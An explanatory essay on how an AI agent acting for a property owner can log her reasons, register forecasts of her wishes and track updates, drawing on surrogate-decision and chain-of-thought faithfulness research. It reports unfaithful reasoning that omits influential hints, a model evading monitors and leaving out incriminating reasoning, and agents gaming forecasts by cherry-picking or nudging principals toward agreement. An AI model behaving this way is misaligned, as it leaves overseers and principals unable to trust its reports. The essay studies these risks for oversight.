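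A stronger reply comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main studies, participants made 100 choices between two rented homes, or two films, that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

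About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their reasons that an outsider can't work out from their behaviour. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes into a choice.

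These results are compatible with the stockings study, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes participants had in front of them, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that nobody would think of as a reason. An owner who says that rent matters more to her than the carpet is making the kind of report that Morris and colleagues found accurate, although their participants had just made a hundred choices and she may have made none.

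### Defending a choice one did not make

Even someone who knows her own reasons well may give reasons for a choice she didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

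Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised this to at most 26%. In the other trials they generally gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made, and raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, so the explanations sometimes still reflected the real choice.

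Little depended on those choices, and an owner probably has firmer views about her flat than about a stranger's face. But such mix-ups may also happen when much more is at stake. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describes a criminal case that appears to involve one. A miscommunication about an eyewitness's choice went unnoticed until the appeal two years later, when the defendant's solicitor reviewed the tapes of the identification.

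This is a problem for the read-back, because if the agent had recorded "accept any dog" and confidently read it back, the owner might have approved it and even explained why. The saved exchange would expose the mistake, because it contains her answer from before the read-back. For the same reason, anyone who questions her after a dispute should ask what she wanted before showing her the agent's summary.

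Asking for reasons may also change the choice. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students who had to explain their feelings about some posters before choosing one to keep tended to choose different posters from students who gave no reasons, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. One explanation is that people who have to give reasons favour whatever is easiest to put into words. It is easier to say that a dog brings in £900 a month than to say why one doesn't want it there. The agent can reduce the risk by asking for the owner's answer before her reason, then asking whether the answer still stands. If she changes it, the log should keep both answers.

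### What the agent did and why it did it

An AI agent produces far more written reasoning than a person does, and a lawyer might hope to use it as testimony. The law professor David Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (June 2026), cautions that "a log of the agent's reasoning" can mean two things. A provenance record covers the agent's instructions, authority, tool use and commitments, with timestamps and signatures. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did. Hoffman thinks the technology for provenance records is well along in development, but doubts that fidelity records exist for most current models.

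In the flat example, the provenance record can show whether the agent had opened the entry on pets and received the previous landlord's reference before it accepted the tenant, and whether the application gave the dog's weight. If the agent accepted at 9:04 and the reference came at 11:30, the agent broke a condition, whatever its reasons were.

To show that the agent relied on a reason the owner never gave, we also need fidelity. The log entry "Owner likes dogs" proves that the agent produced those words, but not that the belief led to the decision.

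We also can't find out by asking the agent in September. Hoffman writes that the answer is "a fresh sentence, composed in the asking", and that the agent may give a different one tomorrow. In discussing how to test explanations, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the related point that the same model can give different answers to identical input, and different explanations of them. An agent that can reread its log may give a more consistent account, but that account then adds nothing to the log. Hoffman has drafted a contract clause that would keep most such material out of disputes over a contract's meaning.

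### Testing written reasoning with hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

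*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The experiment tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These percentages cover only those cases, so they do not mean that three-quarters of all Claude's stated reasons were false. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail in a log is not a sign that it is honest.

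Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied a lot by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that played on the model's tendency to be consistent. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But a letting agent built on one model could clearly acknowledge what influenced it much more often than an agent built on another.

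Similarly, in the flat example, an applicant might write, "Two other agents have already approved me." If that sentence decides the matter but the proxy records only the rent as its reason, the owner will look for the error in the wrong place.

Hint tests may underrate how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, an expert's opinion might prompt a model to look again at an option and find a sound argument for it. That argument would then be part of the real explanation. The paper tests only small and medium-sized models. Even on this view, the owner ought to know about the other agents' approval, so a log that leaves it out would be incomplete.

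It also matters which text the company keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count in which 87.5% of the models' thinking texts acknowledged the hints, but only 28.6% of their answers did. Keyword counts are crude, since a text can mention a hint only to dismiss it, but the gap is too large to ignore. If the letting company keeps the message to the owner but deletes the thinking, it may lose most of the evidence about what influenced the agent.

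Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw reasoning from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation a user sees. They argue that each step can lose information or add distortion, though they did not test this themselves. A summary might drop hesitation and backtracking, so that "She might mind, but the rent is good" becomes "The rent is good". Someone judging blame would want to know that the agent had doubts.

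Readers can also misjudge reasoning even when they have all of it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three AI models to judge other models' analyses of computer code, and gave the jury the code and the correct answers. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, though it called many of the others partially correct. Two human experts agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either, so the task was not impossible. An owner who asks a second AI system to review the first one's log should not treat its approval as proof.

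### Evidence from newer models

The 2025 experiment used models that are now old, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. Anthropic's own audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reasons less faithfully than a predecessor in some scenarios.

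OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, largely in tests where OpenAI had instructed it to try. These results show that a model can leave things out of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but they don't show that ordinary logs are deceptive, since a letting agent would seldom have such instructions.

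Davies and Bearman list three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each needs a different test, and none of the three companies reports results for all of them. An owner therefore can't look up a figure for how far to trust her agent's log.

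More encouraging results come from a test that asks whether an explanation is useful for predicting what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

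(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

An observer whose accuracy rises from 80% to 85% has a gain of 0.05/0.20, or 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They were also more useful than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, so the models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that others lack.

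But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It did not swerve, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

### Using reasons in a dispute

The last example suggests a way to check the letting agent. Suppose it logged that it accepted the dog because the rent would cover the mortgage. Somebody can run the saved model version, with its saved instructions, on copies of the application with one or two details changed. If the stated reason is right, a rent too low to cover the mortgage should make acceptance less likely, and deleting the line about the other agents' approval should make little difference. Each copy needs perhaps 20 runs because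 the answers vary. These runs test how the agent tends to decide. They can't prove what happened on one morning in June, but they are better evidence than a later explanation from the agent.

The agent can also test the owner's stated reason. Before she leaves, the agent can ask her to choose between imaginary tenants in ten pairs that differ in rent, pets and moving dates. If she keeps choosing the tidy tenant over the one who would cover the mortgage, the agent should ask her about the mismatch while she is still there. Ten choices are far fewer than the hundred that Morris and colleagues used, so this test would catch only a large mismatch.

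For any of this to work, the entry must include the facts behind the reason. "I need the rent" is hard to check in September, while a monthly payment and a savings balance are easy. These lines could be added to the entry on pets:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason to accept a small dog | "I need the rent for the mortgage" |
| Reason to hesitate | "I'm worried about the carpet" |
| Facts behind them | Mortgage payment £820 a month; savings cover two empty months; carpet four years old |
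| Source | Owner's own words, after she had answered; answer unchanged |
| Would change the answer | Paying off the mortgage; a tenant without animals at the same rent |
| Check | Chose the tenant who covered the mortgage in 8 of 10 imaginary pairs |

The savings figure explains why a dog that was unwelcome in April might be acceptable in June, after two empty months.

The agent should log its reasons before it accepts a tenant, and keep the raw reasoning as well as any summary. This rules out reasons invented later to answer a complaint. The logged reasons may still not be the real ones, since a model may have settled on its answer before writing them.

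Explanations given after the dispute began deserve little weight, even if they are sincere. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his looks, mannerisms and accent more, and claimed that these traits had made them dislike him. In fact, his coldness had made them dislike the traits. An owner who is angry with her agent over a late payment may likewise blame the dog and believe her own explanation. Her explanation is still worth hearing, because it may lead to something we can check. If she says she had just replaced the carpet when she left, a receipt from February would count for much more than her explanation and would contradict the entry's "four years old".

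## Registering the proxy's predictions in advance

Suppose the owner left without mentioning animals, and in June the agent accepted the tenant with the eight-kilo dog on its own judgement. When the owner complains in September, the agent says it had been nearly certain she would agree. That may be true, but the agent now knows how she reacted and what the carpet will cost, so it could write a convincing account of having been sure or of having had doubts all along.

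If the agent had written "80% likely that she would say yes" in June, in a note it could not alter, there would be much less to argue about. It would have chosen the number before it could know whether the prediction was right, and it couldn't later raise the number to defend its confidence or lower it to look cautious. The evidence it listed would be fixed too, so in September it couldn't add a photograph of her with a spaniel.

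To register a forecast, the agent writes down the question, the possible answers, a probability for each, the evidence it used, and the date. It then gives a copy to someone who has no reason to change it, such as the owner's solicitor, or seals it cryptographically. When the owner answers, someone other than the agent opens the forecast and scores it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | Forecast 14 |
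| Made | 9 June, 8:40, before replying to the applicant |
| Question | Does the owner accept this applicant, who has one eight-kilo dog and offers £900 a month? |
| If she decided today | Yes 0.8, no 0.2 |
| When she returns | Yes 0.65, no 0.35 |
| Evidence | Flat empty for two months; she asked for "a reliable tenant"; nothing from her about animals |
| What counts as an answer | Her first written yes or no to this exact question, put to her by the solicitor |
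| Copy held by | The solicitor |

### Her choice today and her answer on return

The entry has two rows of probabilities because "she'll accept the dog" could mean two things. One is that she would say yes on 9 June if she knew what the agent knew. Doctors and relatives face the same question when they apply substituted judgment, the standard of deciding as the patient would. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls it the "counterfactual question" of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if able.

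The other meaning is that she will say yes in September, after she has seen the flat. An agent could reasonably give this a lower probability because it expects a few scratches on the door. If it registers only one number, it can claim after the dispute that it meant the other prediction. A large gap between the two numbers, such as 0.9 for June and 0.3 for September, shows that the agent expected trouble, and the owner could fairly ask why it didn't write to her.

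AI systems may be poor at distinguishing what a person wants now from what they will want later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that a model might predict a patient's present preferences about a future illness but not what the patient will want once ill. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested something close to this with digital twins, language models that imitate a particular person from information about them. The twins answered a survey from the Covid-19 pandemic. Giving them the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events barely changed how well they predicted people's answers. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770, although the models usually recognised the dates. If the agent's June and September figures never differ, it may not be predicting September at all.

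A prediction is also different from a decision. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, cite experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more when choosing for somebody else than for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person felt as they did. The letting agent might likewise refuse the dog to be safe, even while thinking that the owner would probably accept it. If the log contains only the refusal, the agent will seem to have misjudged what the owner wanted.

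### Answers the agent never sees

Nobody asked the owner in June, so the agent's forecast can't be scored against an answer she gave then. If the agent had asked her, it would not have needed a forecast. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) note in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. In most studies, researchers therefore give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still make decisions, ask what they would want, and have a relative predict their answers separately.

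The owner can do this with her agent. Before she leaves, she answers forty yes-or-no questions of the sort that come up in a letting, on a form the agent can't open. The solicitor draws twenty questions at random, keeps her answers to them sealed, and gives the agent her other twenty answers. The agent then registers a forecast for each sealed answer. Anybody can later compare the forecasts with the sealed answers to see how well the agent predicted her answers in March, whatever either of them now remembers. Comparing that score with the agent's score on the statements she makes on her return helps to show whether the agent misread her or she changed her mind.

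The drawback is that the agent has to work without half of her answers. She shouldn't withhold a firm rule just to test the agent. The agent could avoid this problem by forecasting all forty answers first and then opening the ones it needs, since seeing an answer can't improve a forecast it has already registered.

A proxy may find an answer it is supposed to predict, even when that answer has been withheld from it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and then had a language model predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model was not given those answers, and the researchers screened 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that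 overlapped with the interview. Even so, participants had stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews. An agent with access to its owner's email may likewise find that she told her sister she was "done with dogs". The agent ought to use that email, but because finding an answer is easier than working one out, it should list the email as evidence in its forecast.

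### How well relatives predict

Shalowitz and colleagues summarise a review of 16 studies that used this design. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, producing 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either group.

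Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, give a range of 54% to 68% for surrogates' accuracy and compare it with the 50% that random guessing would achieve. That baseline is too low, because if most patients want the same thing, somebody who knows nothing about a particular patient can easily beat 50%. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases.

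A high rate of agreement can be misleading, as a study of stroke treatment decisions shows. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency department patients who had not had a stroke that day, and the relatives or friends who came with them. Each patient made four treatment choices for an imaginary stroke, and each companion tried to predict them. The predictions were right 76.5% of the time. The third column below, calculated from the published counts, shows how often a companion would have been right by always predicting the patients' most common answer.

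| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| The drug, or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| The drug, or a trial with fixed odds of each treatment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| The drug, or a trial that shifts patients to the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

In all four rows, the surrogates did worse than someone who had never met the patient but knew what most patients say. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

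kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the first choice, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to the drug. If we assigned the surrogates' answers to patients at random, they would still match in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. They actually matched in 96%, so kappa is about (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or 0.18.

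Bryant and colleagues report kappa but think an alternative called AC1 gives a fairer picture, because kappa is low whenever nearly everybody gives the same answer, even if two people hardly ever disagree. AC1 is 0.96 for the first choice, which is reassuring for a hospital that wants to know how often a surrogate will make the choice the patient would have made. But a dispute is usually about a principal who differs from most people, and the study gives little reassurance about those cases. Only five patients refused the drug, and surrogates identified one of them. Five is too few to prove much, but for the last choice, on which patients were split 58 to 42, AC1 and kappa are both about zero.

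The letting agent's twenty correct forecasts may therefore be worth very little, since most landlords would, for example, refuse a tenant who wants to keep a motorbike in the kitchen. The sealed questions should include plenty on which landlords disagree, and the agent's score should appear next to the score for guessing what most landlords say.

### Putting oneself in the principal's place

Surrogates err partly because they project, answering with what they would want for themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that surrogates' decisions often lean towards their own preferences. In their own small study, they asked the members of 12 older couples what chance of success a gruelling treatment would need before they would accept it, once for themselves and once for their partner. With one couple excluded for having unusual wishes, the chance participants required for their partner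 was about nine percentage points lower than the chance they required for themselves. So they did not simply copy their own answers, though in interviews some described falling back on what they themselves would do when they were unsure.

If the owner's brother were her proxy, he could register his forecast of her answer to each question and then write down his own answer. If his wrong forecasts nearly always matched his own answers, he would be projecting. Projecting isn't always a fault, because brothers and sisters often like the same things.

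An AI agent has no property of its own to worry about, but it can predict what a typical person would want instead of what its principal wants. Park and colleagues found this when they gave a model only a person's demographic details. Its answers matched those of a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. When the model also had the person's interview and other survey answers, it matched the uninformed model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The owner can test her agent the same way by running it again with everything about her removed. If its forecasts hardly change, it is predicting what landlords in general would want.

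### Scoring probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't measure how sure the proxy was. In the stroke study, surrogates rated their certainty about the last choice at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and they were right 49% of the time. A scoring rule ought to penalise such high confidence when accuracy is that low, although the rating wasn't strictly a probability.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. If the agent forecasts a 0.8 chance of yes, it scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the owner says yes and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if she says no. The agent's overall score is the average over all its forecasts.

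An agent can't expect to improve its score, where lower is better, by misstating its confidence. If it believes its principal will say yes with probability 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1 would give an expected score of 0.20, and reporting 0.5 would give 0.25 whatever she said.

The score needs a baseline too. If 70% of landlords accept a given kind of applicant, forecasting 0.7 for every landlord gives an average score of 0.21. An agent that averages 0.16 has removed 1 − 0.16/0.21, or about 24%, of that error. Park and colleagues calculated a skill score of this kind for 200 of their participants, with the whole sample's answers to each question as the baseline.

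Even with 20 forecasts, an agent that gets 16 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%. A sample that size is enough to identify an agent that barely knows its principal, but not to tell which of two good agents is more accurate.

### How much accuracy is possible

Nobody can perfectly predict the answers of a person who doesn't always answer the same question the same way. The noise ceiling allows for this by comparing the agent's accuracy with the owner's own consistency. If the owner gives the same answer on two occasions 90% of the time and the agent predicts her answer correctly 70% of the time, the agent has reached 70/90, or 78%, of the attainable accuracy.

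Scoring AI predictors this way became common after the study by Park and colleagues, who repeated their survey with the same people two weeks later. The 2024 version reported that the simulations were 85% accurate, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was relative to how accurately participants reproduced their own answers. A later revision with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched 72.8%, or about 92% of the participants' own rate.

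That score is flattering, because giving everybody the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, or about 75% of the ceiling, without using any information about individuals. A fairer measure starts from that baseline. The simulations covered 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between it and the participants' own consistency, or about two-thirds.

Self-consistency isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy either, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while an agent can predict the steady preference behind them. The owner who would accept a well-behaved dog on seven days out of ten gives the same answer twice only 58% of the time, but an agent that always forecasts yes is right 70% of the time. Dividing the agent's accuracy by her self-consistency, as is usual, would give it 121% of the attainable score. Where the scores are correlations, *Non-identifiability of Explanations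 from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies a standard correction by taking the square root of the reliability as the ceiling, so a reliability of 0.81 allows a correlation of up to 0.9. For the owner who repeats 90% of her yes-or-no answers, and is equally noisy on all of them, the best possible accuracy is about 95%. The agent that scored 70% would then have reached 74% of that maximum.

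### AI systems that imitate a particular person

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, describe other digital twins, each built from more than 500 of a person's answers. These also scored well, predicting further answers with 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the retest benchmark, but they supplied little information about which people differed from the average. A researcher who checks only averages would not notice if the predictions were shuffled among the participants, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, shuffling leaves every average unchanged.

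In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured the problem in four public datasets. They compared the twins with a baseline that predicted the average human answer to each question, and the baseline did better in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They then subtracted the average answer from each person's real and predicted answers, leaving only how that person differed from the average. The predicted differences explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in the real ones.

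Response noise can't explain the rest. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in the differences was stable. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. A person's own earlier answer to a question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the twins recovered about a tenth. An owner who wants her agent to know what she thinks about dogs would do better to tell it directly than to give it her life story.

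The twins' predictions did contain some information about individual participants. When Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants in one dataset, the share of variance explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing. The amount of information depended heavily on the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins' question-specific predictions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

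This may explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Their survey was largely about politics, religion and family, which people talk about at length in a two-hour interview. On economic games played for real money, simulations based on the same interviews did no better than those based on demographic details, and none of the prompted simulations beat predicting the average choice. (Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.) *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered test, lists stereotyping and too little difference between individuals among five distortions in twins. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of a person's personality often stayed close to their predictions for people in general, so their average error could be low even if they captured little about the individual.

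Results are better when the twin has seen the person respond to similar things. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes twins of people who had rated messages about giving up smoking. The twins predicted the exact rating, out of five categories, in at most 49% of cases, but this was substantially better than the other methods tried. They got the relative order of messages right in 66% to 75% of cases, and the order is all a letting agent needs when it has to choose between two applicants.

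### Predicting patients' wishes from data

The rule that matched surrogates in 2007 was a preliminary version of a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that uses the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formally proposing the predictor in 2014. They suggested gathering the data by surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences.

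*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes what its researchers call the first proof of concept using machine learning. They trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether somebody would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. The base rate also matters, because if 60% of the sample wanted resuscitation, for example, predicting yes for everybody would have been right 60% of the time, only about 11 points below the best model.

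A model based on similar people will fail for a patient whose preferences differ from theirs. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* therefore proposes a personalised version (P4), in which a language model learns from material the patient has produced, such as emails and posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that if a patient's emails discuss ventilators, a relative can read them, and if they discuss only football, it is hard to see what a model could learn from them about ventilators.

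The dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out evidence that bears on a question without answering it. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews answered one in ten survey questions outright and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), simple statistical learners trained on 20 of a person's moral choices predicted that person's other choices with up to 82.4% accuracy, so the choices did contain usable information. Language models given the same 20 examples hardly improved. A personalised predictor's value seems to depend on the model and the material, and both can be tested on held-back answers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project in Singapore, avoids part of the dilemma by giving patients structured scenarios instead of relying on whatever they happened to write.

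Even an accurate predictor would leave open who should decide. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy, but surrogates generally thought they should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one, because they had tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care.

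### How registered forecasts can mislead

A forecast that "the owner will be happy with the tenant" is nearly impossible to get wrong, because the agent can decide later what "happy" means. Medical scenarios have been vague too. One told patients that recovery from a coma was "unlikely", which one person could read as one chance in five and another as one in a thousand. If a patient and a surrogate then disagree, they may have been picturing different odds. In the forecast for the flat, the agent therefore gives the dog's weight and the rent, and specifies in advance what will count as an answer.

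An agent can also look good by forecasting only what is easy. Surrogates were right 68% of the time across the whole review, but 78% of the time in the scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues could use for their comparison, probably because many of those scenarios concerned familiar matters such as comas and CPR. An agent that chooses its own questions can gain ten percentage points in the same way without knowing the owner any better. The solicitor should therefore choose the questions and treat a missing forecast as a forecast of 0.5.

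Sealing does not stop an agent from making many forecasts and revealing only the best. Someone who answers twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If they seal 50 different sets of answers, the chance that at least one set does that well is about 65%, and an AI system can write 50 sets in a few minutes. Numbering the forecasts helps if the solicitor keeps the count and opens all of them. Researchers have a milder form of this problem when they add analyses after registering a study. Park and colleagues disclose that their original registration did not cover the combined interview and survey simulations that produced the 72.8% figure, so readers can decide how much to discount it.

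The hardest failure to detect is a proxy making its own forecast come true. If the agent has registered a forecast that the owner will approve in September, cheerful messages about pets could win her approval and so improve the agent's score. This can happen without the agent intending it, because a company that trains its agents to score well on return statements may end up with agents that are good at getting their principals to agree. Having the solicitor ask the question stops the agent from controlling the wording, but it doesn't undo the effect of five months of messages. The answers she sealed in March don't have this problem, because the agent had no chance to influence them after making its forecast.

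## Logging updates while the principal is away

Suppose the owner said on 14 March that she could live with a small dog, the agent accepted the eight-kilo dog on 9 June, and she came home on 1 September saying she wants no dogs. If she really changed her mind, she did so during those 171 days. The agent acted on day 87, so if every day is equally likely, there is a 51% chance that it acted on a view she no longer held.

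One more answer from the middle of her absence helps a lot. Under the March entry, the agent was due to ask her again on 1 June. If she still said yes then, she changed her mind during the remaining 92 days, and the agent acted only eight days into that period. The chance that it acted after she changed her mind drops from 51% to about 9%. This assumes that her June answer was her usual one. If one answer in nine differs from her usual one, as in the earlier retest example, the chance is about 17%, because she may already have turned against dogs by June and said yes anyway.

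An answer from after the act is useful too. All the rows below start from a yes in March.

| 1 June | 1 July | 1 September | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | She changed her mind after the agent acted |
| Yes | No | No | She changed her mind in June, before or after the agent acted |
| No | No | No | She changed her mind before the agent acted, and it had her answer |
| No | Yes | No | Response noise, or a passing mood |

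The July answer is easiest to interpret if she doesn't yet know about the tenant's dog, but an agent shouldn't withhold that news just to get a clearer record.

Asking more often shortens the gaps between answers, but it also produces more stray answers through noise alone. When an answer differs from the last one, the agent should therefore ask again a few days later and put off anything hard to undo until then.

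### What to do with new information

Many updates arrive without the agent asking. In May the owner might write, "Honestly, no animals. My friend's spaniel has just eaten my passport." She may have changed her mind, or she may be joking. In *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), an AI memory system chooses among six responses to a message like this. In the log for the flat, they might look like this.

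| Choice | When it fits | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Retain the old preference | The message doesn't bear on it | "Joke about a passport. Pets entry unchanged" |
| Add a new one | The subject is new | "No tenants who foster animals. Not discussed before" |
| Narrow the old one | It still holds in some circumstances | "Small dogs fine, but only if the dog is gone before her sister visits in September" |
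| Revise it | She has replaced it | "No dogs from 20 May. Replaces entry of 14 March" |
| Hold the claim | Its source or meaning is doubtful | "Applicant's letter says she now accepts all dogs. Unconfirmed, not in use" |
| Ask | The agent can't tell, and the decision matters | "Asked on 20 May whether this applies to tenants' dogs" |

Whichever it chooses, the agent should never overwrite the old entry. If it replaces "small dog" with "no dogs" and deletes the original, nobody can show in September that the agent was right to let a dog owner view the flat in April.

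The log should also record separate dates for when the principal's preference changed, when she told the agent, and when the agent updated its entry. She might turn against dogs on 12 May and write to the agent on 20 May, but the agent might not process her message until 11 June. The agent would be wrong about her preference from 12 May, but it would be at fault only for the delay after 20 May.

Holding a claim can delay or lose a real instruction. CAPTURE keeps a held claim out of its decisions and drops it after 14 days unless something confirms it, though a copy stays in an audit log. It also requires repeated evidence before it replaces a lasting preference. That makes sense for a system that infers people's tastes from conversation, but an owner who writes "no dogs from today" has given an order, which should take effect without her having to repeat it.

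### How often events change what people want

The owner may also report an event without mentioning what follows from it. If she writes in May that her allergic sister is moving in with her in September, her answer about dogs may well have changed, even though she didn't mention them.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks in *HorizonBench* to measure how often events change preferences. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, then picked and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

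An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. The share of events depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

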